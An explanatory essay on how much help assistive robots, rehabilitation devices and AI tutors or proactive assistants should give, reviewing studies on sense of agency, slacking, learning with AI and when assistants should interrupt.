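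This rule generally reduces the help when the user steers against it. But the rule also takes closeness into account, so someone reaching past a mug for a box may get unwanted help toward the mug as her hand passes it.

### Twenty-four people and a dial

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University let users set α themselves. They recruited 24 people, more than half of them aged 18 to 24, to steer a seven-joint robot arm towards objects on a table. Pushing the joystick moved the hand forwards, backwards or sideways, and twisting it moved the hand up or down. The robot's command always pointed straight to a position just in front of the object. The system blended only the directions of the two commands. The joystick set the speed, so even at α = 1 the arm moved only while the user was operating the joystick.

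In the first part of the study, the researchers chose α without telling participants its value. Each participant made five pairs of grasps and said which grasp in each pair had involved more help. Most could tell when α differed by 0.2 or more, but not when it differed by 0.1. After the second grasp in each pair, participants also rated four statements about their sense of agency on a five-point scale, such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw."

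Ratings for all four statements fell as α rose, most steeply in the middle of the range. Performance, which the researchers measured by how short the hand's path was, improved with more automation. Across all the rated grasps, the correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, so paths tended to be longer when people felt more in control.

That correlation is moderate, and there were exceptions. In some grasps at high α, the path was close to the shortest possible while the person's average rating stayed above 3, the neutral point. A designer could therefore aim for nearly the best performance without making users feel that they have lost control. However, the conditions favoured automation, because the robot always knew which object the person was supposed to grasp and there were no obstacles.

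In the second part, participants could use a dial to change α before or during each grasp. They made 192 grasps in total, of a tall bottle and a golf ball on a tee. The dial always started at 0.5, and the average α was at or close to 0.5 in 53.6 per cent of grasps. It was around 1 in 20.3 per cent and at 0 in only 4.7 per cent. Participants changed α during a third of the grasps, but the change was large enough that they were likely to feel it in only 15.6 per cent of all grasps.

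The starting position probably influenced these choices, as Collier and colleagues acknowledge. They also suspect that people were too busy with the joystick to adjust a dial. But those who turned it all or nearly all the way chose full automation about four times as often as full manual control. They did so even though the first part of the study had linked automation to a weaker sense of agency. Perhaps they cared more about an easy grasp than about agency, or perhaps automation feels different when people choose it themselves. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, because participants rated their sense of agency only when the researchers had set α.

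### Do people prefer the slower option?

Collier and colleagues cite several earlier experiments as signs that people will accept worse performance to keep control. *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) reports one of them, a three-week trial with ten people with spinal cord injuries, randomly divided into two groups. One group steered every movement of a robot arm. The other clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm reached out and grasped it. Once a week, participants practised picking up six objects from two shelves.

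The automatic arm was faster and needed fewer clicks. But on a questionnaire about how the device affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, scored from −3 to 3, users of the automatic arm averaged 2.00, while those who steered the arm themselves averaged 2.19.

The difference is small for a study of ten people, and the automatic group scored higher on self-esteem (1.90 against 1.70). Each participant used only one mode, so none could say which they preferred. Satisfaction with the automatic arm was strongly correlated with needing fewer clicks (−0.90 between satisfaction and clicks), while satisfaction with the manual arm was only weakly correlated (−0.30). People may be more patient with their own slowness than with a machine's. With so few participants, though, one or two unusual people could have produced this pattern.

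Gopinath and colleagues had 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, compare using a robot arm with no help and with three preset amounts of help. Participants then asked for "more" or "less" help until they were satisfied, while an operator adjusted the settings. Each person did this for two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds. In seven rounds, the setting they chose was clearly slower than the maximum help they had already tried. In 14 rounds, it required more switching between joystick modes than the maximum help did.

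Some people therefore gave up speed or ease to keep more control. But this was not the usual choice, because the chosen setting was not clearly slower in the other 27 rounds.

For the second task, uninjured people reduced the arm's help, although their performance got worse, while people with spinal cord injuries increased it. A designer who had tested the arm only on the uninjured volunteers, whose average age was 26, would have concluded that users want less help as they gain experience. Four injured men are too few to establish the opposite, but their choices are a good reason to be careful with results such as those from the dial. Collier and colleagues themselves warn against applying their findings directly to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

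### Feeding robots

Eating is a good test of shared control because it involves many small decisions. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, asked ten people with mobility impairments to eat fruit from a robot's fork. In the least automated mode, the user chose how the robot speared the fruit, the angle at which it offered it, and when it approached. In each of three other modes, the robot made one of these decisions instead. Eight more people judged the modes from videos.

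Collier and colleagues report that participants tended to prefer the modes that took more effort and gave them more control, though neither group showed a statistically significant preference. Automating one decision did not make the meal feel like less work, so people had little to gain from giving up that decision.

Even the least automated mode left the movements to the robot. One participant, who had his own robot arm, estimated that steering it manually to eat a single piece of fruit would take about 45 minutes, compared with an average of a minute and a half in the study. Another wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. With these users, it is most useful to ask which decisions they want to keep.

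The answer may change during a meal. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues found this in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, when a man with quadriplegia used their robot at home for five days. He had helped design it and is one of the paper's authors. In poor light the robot could not reliably find his face, and he did not want it coming near his eyes, so he steered the fork himself. He also worked out a resting position for the arm from which one button press would bring the fork to his mouth. He found it "weirdly empowering" to eat this way, even if it took three times as long.

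He did not want control over everything. When the researchers showed him how the robot mapped obstacles around him, he told them to automate that completely. He enjoyed the robot more at dinner than at breakfast, when he felt he should be working but could not work while eating because the robot needed his attention. He expected his carers to lose patience if setting it up took too long, and thought that would be reasonable. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) likewise lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability among the remaining barriers.

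### Nine patients and a yogurt

The feeding robots described so far gave users decisions to make. In a palliative care hospital in Barcelona, patients said that a robot supported their autonomy even though it left them very few decisions. In *Relational autonomy with robots*, Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) studied nine patients with severe mobility problems as each ate five snacks with a robot. Three patients started each step with a button, three by looking at the robot and opening their mouths, and three used a version that also talked. The researchers noticed no difference between the three versions in how the meals went.

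The patients could not choose their snack. One asked for custard and got non-fat yogurt, because custard ran off the spoon. Patients usually waited about 20 minutes while an engineer adjusted the robot, sometimes with seven or more people in a small shared room. Eating half to three-quarters of a yogurt then took at least ten minutes, and some of the weaker patients stopped because they were tired. Yet in interviews the patients were very positive about their autonomy and well-being.

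Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this with a relational account of autonomy, like the one Kropf applies to dementia. The patients already depended on nurses, relatives and equipment for almost everything, and the robot brought more people and attention into that network. When an 86-year-old woman was asked if she wanted to keep eating with the robot, she said yes, "with many people", and explained that she meant the people who came with it.

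Her answer suggests a simpler explanation, that she liked the company. The researchers also acknowledge that people may respond positively because someone is studying them. Either way, the interviews are poor evidence for leaving a patient alone with a feeding robot, since this would remove the visitors. Another patient, who needed help with every meal, said he cared most that the person feeding him was comfortable.

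### Wheelchairs that override the driver

A wheelchair that prevents collisions can use a much more abrupt rule than blending. It follows the driver's commands until its sensors detect an obstacle, then does not move any closer. In the formula, α jumps from 0 towards 1. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) describes an add-on of this kind, which also plays spoken prompts to help the driver get round the obstacle.

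This takes control away just when the driver is trying to move. But without it, some of the people it is meant for would not be allowed to drive a powered wheelchair, because of the danger, and would have to wait for someone to push them. *Wheelchair as a nexus*, which reports interviews with older stroke survivors in China, describes a participant who worried that he would not be able to control an electric wheelchair but found it troublesome to need a carer whenever he used a manual one. A chair that sometimes overruled his steering might still give him more freedom.

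Whether an anti-collision system limits a wheelchair driver depends on when it intervenes. To get her knees under a table, a driver has to approach something that a simple sensor would count as an obstacle. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) tested an anti-collision system with experienced wheelchair drivers who had neurological disabilities, and its main measure was the number of collisions. Safety is a sensible thing to measure first, but a chair that never moved would have no collisions, so the count cannot show whether drivers got where they wanted to go.

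*CoNav Chair* (2025) offers some evidence of users' preferences, from a wheelchair with manual, shared and fully automatic modes. Fifteen participants preferred shared control, six preferred manual and none preferred full automation. Those who had used a joystick or a wheelchair before were more likely to choose manual control. Shared control may therefore appeal most to beginners, although some participants also noticed a delay between moving the joystick and the chair's response, which would bother an experienced driver more.

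### How risk changes what people want

The best amount of automation also depends on what could go wrong. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. The first was fully automatic. The second also worked by itself, but the user had taught it what to do. A professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth.

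For watering plants and fetching the post, people mostly preferred one of the two robots that worked on their own. For making a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medicine after an operation, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they operated themselves first, and the fully automatic one came last. The robot they operated themselves was also the most common first choice for feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother. Some would rather have a stranger operate the robot than leave these tasks to a machine, but those who distrusted such operators preferred a robot they had taught.

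A statistical model of the ratings predicted a sense of agency of 3.4 out of 5 for the robot the user operated, 2.5 for the robot the user had taught, and 1.5 for the fully automatic robot. Yang and colleagues conclude that teaching a robot preserves much of the user's sense of agency. Teaching helps, but 2.5 is still below the middle of the scale.

The answers also came from people aged 18 to 34, recruited at a university, who were only imagining the robots. Someone actually recovering from an operation may be in too much pain to steer a robot to the medicine cabinet. Some participants gave a lower rank to the robot they would operate themselves because they doubted they could control it well.

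### When automation strengthens the sense of agency

Collier and colleagues cite four studies in which more automation could make people feel more in control rather than less. In one, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that people took credit for improvements in their performance that came from automatic assistance, even when they knew about the assistance.

The comparator model, a leading theory of the sense of agency, can explain both results. In this model, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happens, and feel less in control if they notice a mismatch. If the arm veers away from the joystick's direction, the user notices a mismatch immediately. But if she is thinking about the cup rather than the path, she notices a mismatch when she steers the arm clumsily past the cup, not when the arm reaches it. Collier and colleagues asked only about the arm's movement,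 so their survey may have missed the satisfaction of getting hold of the object.

Designers might therefore preserve the user's sense of agency by making corrections too small to notice, or by helping only once the user's aim is clear. Either approach could make a device more pleasant to use. But a user who mistakes the motors' work for her own may overestimate what she can do without them, which matters if she is using the device to recover a skill.

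## Help that replaces effort and slows learning

People who are helped with a task can end up worse at it than people who are left alone. *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients* (Avorn and Langer, 1982) reports a trial with 72 residents and a jigsaw puzzle. Helpers assisted one group with the puzzle, only encouraged a second, and did not visit a third. The assisted residents got worse at the puzzle and ended up doing worse than the group that had no visits.

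Neither a lack of company nor a lack of practice can explain this, because the assisted residents had visitors, while the third group had neither visitors nor practice. Perhaps the assisted residents came to believe that they needed the help. We can't tell from the trial whether help with dressing or washing has the same effect.

### How a robot came to carry the whole arm

People can also cut back their effort without noticing when a machine will do the work, which rehabilitation researchers call slacking. *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) measured this in 11 people with lasting arm weakness after a stroke. Each wore Pneu-WREX, an air-powered frame that supports the arm, and moved a cursor on a screen by moving their hand. They followed a target back and forth 20 times between two points 30 centimetres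 apart. The robot gave no help at first. It learned to push harder wherever the hand strayed from the target, building a map of how much help the person needed in each part of their reach.

With a standard controller, designed only to reduce error, the robot gradually took over the lifting. Participants were trying to move the whole time, but the upward push rose until it carried nearly 100 per cent of the arm's weight. This happened to people with mild weakness as well as severe, so the map no longer reflected what they could do. In another run, participants relaxed for five movements and then joined in. The robot kept lifting about as hard as before, because the error was already small and the program adjusted its force only to reduce error.

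Wolbrecht and colleagues then added a term to the controller that gradually reduces the robot's help. The robot backed off when a relaxed participant began to try, and its push settled at a level that matched the person's impairment. The hand strayed further from the target, but the average error stayed below 2 centimetres. A designer who compared the two controllers by movement error alone would have chosen the earlier one, which did all the lifting for the participant.

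To choose the rate of decay, the team asked volunteers to stay passive and raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring their hand into a target 2.5 centimetres across. The team then used the highest rate that had worked, so that even someone who made no effort could reach the target.

Reinkensmeyer, Wolbrecht and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of 3D, Assist-as-Needed Robotic Arm/Hand Movement Training*, describe slacking as subconscious and say that people without strokes do it too, so it doesn't mean that the participants were lazy.

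### A race between two kinds of forgetting

The corrected controller is an example of assist-as-needed control, which gives only the help required and reduces it as the person manages more. In simplified form, the help on the next movement is a fixed share of the help on the last one, plus a correction for the last error:

R(next) = f × R(last) + g × error(last)

R is the robot's force, f is the share it keeps from one movement to the next, and g sets how strongly it reacts to error. If f is 1, the help never falls while the error is zero. If f is 0.9, it falls by 10 per cent per movement. In the experiment it took about 40 newtons to lift a relaxed arm. Starting from there, and with no error, ten movements would reduce the help to

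40 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 14 newtons

If the arm sags before then, the second term adds help back. (The real device decays continuously, and mainly in the part of the map where the hand is, so it does not forget what the person needs elsewhere.)

People seem to follow a rule of the same form. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) models a person's muscle force on each step as a share of the force on the last step plus a correction for error. This accounts for slacking, because if a robot removes the error, each step's force is only a share of the last, and the person's effort fades.

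In an invented example of how the two rules interact, an arm weighs 40 newtons. After each movement, the person and the robot each add half of the lifting force that was missing, and the person keeps 90 per cent of their previous effort. The table shows the force each settles at, depending on how much of its previous help the robot keeps.

| Share of help the robot keeps | Person lifts | Robot lifts | Force still missing |
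|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 N | 40 N | 0 N |
| 95% | 12.5 N | 25 N | 2.5 N |
| 90% | 18.2 N | 18.2 N | 3.6 N |
| 80% | 23.5 N | 11.8 N | 4.7 N |

In the first row, the person ends up lifting nothing, although every movement succeeds and nobody chose this result. In the last row, the person lifts twice as much as the robot, though the arm sags slightly. Suppose a weaker person can lift only 10 newtons. A robot that keeps 80 per cent of its help will settle at about 21 newtons for this person, while one that keeps all of it will still settle at 40. Wolbrecht and colleagues found this pattern.

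### Why charging for help makes it fade

The decay may look like a trick that engineers added to fix a fault. Emken and colleagues show that it follows from asking the robot to keep two things small at once, the error and its own help. The robot chooses its force R on the next step to minimise

J = ½e² + ½λR²

where e is the error that remains on that step and λ (lambda) is the price of help.

The limb behaves like a spring of stiffness K, so one more unit of help reduces the error by 1/K. The cost is lowest when a little more help would save exactly as much in error as it adds in price:

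e/K = λR

Let N be the help that would remove the error completely. Any force that is missing leaves an error in proportion, so e = (N − R)/K. Putting this into the line above and solving for R gives

R = N/(1 + λK²)

If help carries no penalty (λ = 0), the robot supplies all the help needed. With any positive penalty, it supplies slightly too little, so the person always has some error left to correct.

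The robot still has to predict N, and for this it uses the person's learning rule. On the last step the person supplied whatever the robot did not, apart from the error, and will keep a share f_H of that effort. As a result, N contains f_H times the robot's last help, along with terms for the last error and the impairment. Dividing by 1 + λK² gives the share of its help that the robot keeps:

f_R = f_H/(1 + λK²)

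Whenever the robot's help is penalized, f_R is smaller than f_H, so the robot reduces its help faster than the person reduces their effort. For example, with f_H at 0.9 and λK² at 0.125, f_R is 0.8. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* says that the robot must "out forget" the human, or the person comes to rely on it completely.

Emken and colleagues tested the controller on ten unimpaired people walking on a treadmill. A robot pushed the left leg too high at each step and also helped the walker resist the push. Because a person's steps naturally vary, the error never quite reached zero, so the robot would have kept helping indefinitely. The team therefore had the robot ignore normal variation, and the help faded away. The paper stresses that healthy people adapting to a push differ from patients recovering from a stroke.

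### Does more effort bring more recovery?

Wolbrecht's study did not test recovery, but Reinkensmeyer and colleagues did in 2012, in 26 people with moderate to severe arm weakness after a stroke. They trained for 24 hours over two months, mainly with either Pneu-WREX or conventional exercises at a table. On the Fugl-Meyer scale, which rates arm movement from 0 to 66, the robot group gained 3.0 points and the other group 0.9. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), even on a test that looked only for an advantage to the robot. The robot group also played computer games and lifted their arms against gravity, so any advantage may not have come from the decaying help.

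Giving both groups the same robot and changing only the help makes for a fairer comparison. Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, found 13 randomised trials of roughly this kind. In the most relevant, Cho and Song (2019) gave 38 people with long-standing weakness either assist-as-needed or constant help for six weeks. The assist-as-needed group gained 4.0 points, compared with 2.0 for the constant-help group.

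Other results are less favourable to assist-as-needed. *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury* found no clinical advantage over fixed help that patients triggered themselves, though the trial had too few participants to detect a modest one. Reducing help on a timetable may not be enough either. In *Bimanual motor skill learning and robotic assistance*, people learned no more with help that shrank in preset steps than they did practising without it, whether or not they had had a stroke. Emken's controller instead reduces help only as fast as the person's errors allow.

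Some trials favour more help. In one with 13 people, a hand robot that helped throughout the programme produced a gain of 9.1 points, against 5.8 for a robot that helped only in the second half. But *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* reports that the average time since stroke was 14 months in the first group and 58 months in the second, so the groups may not have had the same prospects to begin with.

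*Robotic Assistance for Training Finger Movement Using a Hebbian Model* provides stronger evidence that extra help need not slow learning. Thirty people with hand weakness after a stroke played a musical game for three weeks, making about 8,000 finger movements each. A robot gave one group enough help to hit 82 per cent of the targets and the other enough to hit 55 per cent. The groups did equally well on the main measure, the number of small blocks a person can move in a minute. The group with more help was more motivated and did better on some secondary measures, especially if their fingers were badly affected.

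This result is more consistent with slacking than it first appears, because the researchers designed the training so that both groups exerted the same effort. Help may do little harm, and some good, as long as people keep trying. Two trials in Choudhuri's review tested a related idea by making a robot respond to brain signals that showed the person was attempting or imagining a movement. In the first, with 30 severely affected people, this worked much better than help unrelated to their intentions. The second, with 74 participants, found no significant difference between the groups.

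Choudhuri and colleagues pooled nine trials and found an average advantage of 0.43 standard deviations for the experimental groups. The plausible range ran from just below zero to 0.86, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. The average is also weak evidence on whether help should fade, because some experimental groups got more help than their comparison group, while others got help that adapted to them. The review also excluded trials in which one group had to try harder than the other, which are the trials where slacking would show up.

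*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites more direct evidence from an analysis in which patients who slacked more recovered less. Slacking may have limited their recovery, or patients with the poorest prospects may have had the most reason to let the robot do the work.

### Practice with an answer always at hand

A chatbot that answers at once can complete a student's homework correctly whether or not the student has worked anything out, much as the first Pneu-WREX controller did with arm movements. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mathematics classes at a large high school in Turkey. The study involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

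Some students practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which used teachers' advice and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only the usual resources, such as the textbook. All of them then took a test without AI. The table compares each AI group with the students who practised without AI, using the figures in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

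| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No different |

Hints prevented the harm, but they did not teach students more than the textbook did. A school that looked only at the practice problems would have thought both versions worked, and that GPT Tutor worked very well.

The researchers suspect that students used GPT Base as a crutch. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults had AI help for only about ten minutes. In the first of three experiments, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone.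 Those who had had AI solved 57 per cent of these problems and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

Liu and colleagues point out why these figures exaggerate the effect. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not those who could copy answers from the AI. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The AI group still performed worse with the better design, but the claim about persistence looks weaker.

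Nobody forgets how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. The people with AI probably missed some practice, and may have resented going back to hard work for a payment that did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues also asked how people had used the AI:

| Use of AI in the second experiment | Share of the AI group | Problems solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% |
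| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, without AI | – | 77% |

The three AI groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored the answers it offered may have cared more about fractions. Bastani's trial is better evidence on hints because it assigned them at random.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards than those without it, and they did not work significantly faster. Engineers who delegated the work to the AI tended to learn less than those who engaged with its output.

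In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), AI saved students time. On one task, students with AI took 5.9 minutes on average, compared with 11.4 minutes for those without it. But in a quiz straight afterwards, 48 per cent of the AI group correctly recalled a line of code from their own submission, compared with 85 per cent of the others. By a later quiz, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Professional programmers forget lines of code too, so this matters less than the AI group's lower score on the quiz as a whole.

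The longer studies are observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, between 2018 and 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly, but there was no such pattern among users linked to elite competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI differently, or they may have reached the elite because they practise anyway.

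### Why some students learned more with AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite of Bastani's result. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, and randomly chose which of them could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

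These students used ordinary ChatGPT, so the absence of special safeguards cannot by itself explain why others learned less. They used it differently. Over half of those allowed AI had it explain concepts, and only 9 per cent of users mainly had it do the work for them. That group handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage had gone a week later. On average, access to AI also moved some study time from writing to reading and searching. The AI took over part of the essay, while the tests covered the subject. With fraction problems, however, the work that the AI takes over is the skill that the test measures.

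The students also had a reason to learn, because the researchers told them at the start that they would face tests and paid them partly for their performance. Liu's participants had no such incentive and did not know when they would lose access to the AI. This may be why so many of them settled for answers, but no trial has tested this by varying the incentive and the tool together.

Existing skill may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but did not improve junior lawyers' later work. Senior lawyers can presumably tell what is good about a draft and do the same in their next one.

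Tutoring systems try to get this kind of engagement from everyone. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a teacher-led active-learning class. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 UK secondary school pupils in which an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors on every learning outcome. However, a human tutor checked each message before the pupil saw it, so the result may not hold for an unsupervised chatbot.

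Another approach is to delay the help. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students had to write a hint for someone else's faulty program before seeing the AI's hint, then revise their own. This guarantees a first attempt, but it took longer than the other versions of the exercise, so a company whose app competes on speed has little reason to offer it.

Hints and delays limit how much help a student gets, but they do not necessarily reduce it as the student improves. Emken's rule suggests how a tutor could do so. The tutor would try to minimize hints, giving a slightly smaller one than the student seems to need and going back to a larger one after a mistake. It would have to judge mistakes on work the student had done alone, because answers the tutor had supplied would contain no errors and would not show what the student could do.

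### When replacing effort is right

People who ask for help usually want the task done rather than a lesson. If someone needs a letter in a language she doesn't want to learn, hints would only get in her way. If a man with quadriplegia eats with a robot arm and cannot regain the use of his own, the robot does not slow his recovery, and what matters is how much of the meal he controls.

But it is easy to give up on an ability too early. Many of the stroke patients in these trials were more than six months past their stroke, and they still improved a little. How much help they need also varies. *Impact of the robotic-assistance level on upper extremity function in stroke patients* suggests more help for people with severe weakness and less for those with mild weakness, although it did not assign the levels of help at random. Without enough help, a severely affected person may be unable to practise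 the movement at all.

Wanting only the result is also a weaker reason to delegate a task when the person has to check the work. A programmer who never plans to write a certain kind of code again can reasonably delegate it, but if nobody else will review the code, she needs to know enough to spot a mistake.

The same person may want both kinds of help on the same day. After a stroke, a man might want his robot to make him work for every reach in the morning, but to lift the fork for him at dinner, when he is tired. The robot's sensors would measure the same weak arm and movement error both times, so he needs a way to tell it which kind of help he wants.

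## When an assistant should speak up, offer help or stay silent

People often want help without asking for it, and often get help they don't want, so a system that can act without being asked has to guess whether its help is wanted. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed choosing the action with the highest expected value for the user. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It used that estimate to choose between opening the calendar with the details filled in, asking whether to do so, and doing nothing.

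### The threshold for acting

Let g be what the person gains from help they want, and c what they lose from help they don't want, both compared with the system staying silent. On average, acting brings the person

p × g − (1 − p) × c

and doing nothing brings zero. Acting is therefore better when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × c. Adding p × c to both sides and dividing by g + c gives the threshold:

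p > c/(g + c)

If unwanted help does 3 units of harm and wanted help brings 2 units of benefit, the system should act only when p, the probability that help is wanted, is above 3/5, or 0.6. If its objective counts the harm as only 0.5, perhaps because its designers carefully recorded accepted offers but hardly recorded annoyance, the threshold falls to 0.5/2.5, or 0.2.

The table applies both thresholds to twenty moments in an invented day. The values use the person's real cost of 3.

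| Chance that the person wants help | Number of moments | Average value of each interruption | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | +1.5 | Acts | Acts |
| 0.7 | 3 | +0.5 | Acts | Acts |
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | Silent | Acts |
| 0.3 | 6 | −1.5 | Silent | Acts |
| 0.1 | 4 | −2.5 | Silent | Silent |
| Total for the person | 20 | | +4.5 | −7 |

With the higher threshold, the system interrupts five times, and the person welcomes about four of the interruptions. With the lower one, it interrupts 16 times, the person welcomes about eight, and the system leaves the person worse off that day than if it had never spoken. But the lower threshold looks better to the designer, because the expected number of accepted offers rises from 3.9 to 8.2 and the system's own score, which uses an interruption penalty of 0.5, rises from 7.25 to 12.5. Training the system to estimate p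 more accurately would not help, because the probabilities in this example are already correct. A reward that counted only accepted offers would set the penalty to zero, and the system would speak up whenever there was any chance that the person would accept.

### Asking first

Asking usually annoys people less than unwanted action does, but it delays help they want. Suppose asking takes away half a point whether or not the person wants help. It then scores 1.5 if they do and −0.5 if they don't, an average of 2p − 0.5, where p is the probability that they want help. Asking is better than silence when p is above 0.25, and acting is better than asking only when p is above about 0.83. Over the same twenty moments, the system would act twice, ask 14 times and leave the person 8.8 points better off.

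That total holds only if the fourteenth question is no more irritating than the first. If each question subtracted a full point, the system would gain nothing by asking at any of the twenty moments.

Horvitz expected the harm from unwanted or missing help to vary with the situation. Unwanted help is worse when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for offering it. Going without help is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. He also found that people took longer to be ready for the calendar when an email was long, so LookOut adjusted its timing to the length of the message. If the user did not answer a question, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

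Users could set the costs or choose the two thresholds directly. They could also switch LookOut to a manual mode, in which it only put a red tick on its icon when it would otherwise have acted. LookOut's successors handle language much better, but many give users less control over when they speak.

### Unrequested suggestions for programmers

Some of the best measurements come from programming, where software can record what people do with each suggestion. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Xia and colleagues had 18 programmers complete three tasks, each with a different assistant. One assistant waited for prompts. The other two also started conversations and edited code unasked, and one of these showed where it was working with a cursor. The programmers rated the waiting assistant 1.6 on a seven-point scale of disruption, the one with the cursor 3.8 and the one without it 4.6, though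 the difference between the last two could be due to chance.

The two proactive assistants intervened 398 times. The programmers used 212 of these interventions, ignored or missed 138, and looked at the other 48 but rejected them. If the ignored or missed interventions did no harm, speaking up was worthwhile overall as long as a rejected intervention did less than about 4.4 times as much harm as a used one did good. Many participants felt more efficient, but they did not finish significantly faster.

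The programmers did spend less time making sense of each reply, about 19 seconds instead of 35. Pu and colleagues suggest this was because the help came at the right moment. The replies may also have been easier to understand, since many only acknowledged a finished block of code and asked whether the programmer needed anything else.

A pause in typing was a poor cue for the assistant to offer help. The team had hoped to reach programmers when their minds were free, but those who stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to try the problem themselves first. Offering help after a natural break, such as running the program, generally worked better. Debugging accounted for 26 per cent of all interactions but only 7 per cent of disruptions. But two participants did not want unrequested help after an error because they feared it would introduce more errors.

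Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested a quieter design in real work. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant from the software company JetBrains for five days. At certain moments it displayed a small notice, which they could open, dismiss or ignore. They opened 52 per cent of the notices that appeared after a commit, which saves finished work to the project's history. Just after rejecting an AI edit, they opened 31 per cent of the notices and dismissed 62 per cent. One developer compared these notices to advertising.

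If we treat these shares as rough estimates of p, both moments exceed the 0.25 needed for asking in the worked example, but neither reaches the 0.6 needed for acting. A notice is in effect a question. The team chose it because developers in an earlier round had found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself.

Opening a suggestion does not mean it helped, and only 27 per cent of the developers rated the suggestions in the chat as reliable. The number of machines in use also fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day, so the share of notices that people opened may have stayed steady only because the developers who disliked the notices had stopped using the assistant.

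Preferences about control varied, sometimes within one person. One developer wanted the chat to open without asking after a failed edit, but also found it annoying to dismiss notices. Both preferences make sense if questions bother him.

Bad timing can also make later suggestions worse. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites research in which developers often dismissed suggestions without reading them when an assistant offered them too eagerly. A system that learns from those dismissals cannot distinguish bad suggestions from ones the developer never read.

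### Agents that make the first move

Personal agents bring the same decision into the rest of life. OpenAI began cautiously with a feature that researches topics for the user without a prompt, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). BGR's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Pulse, A New Way To Start Conversations With AI* reported that Pulse would send one update a day, in the morning, on subjects the user had chosen. A year later the company launched Dots, agents that keep working between conversations. Users define what a dot can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Since late October, some American subscribers have also been able to turn on texting, which lets the dot send them updates that "may be relevant".

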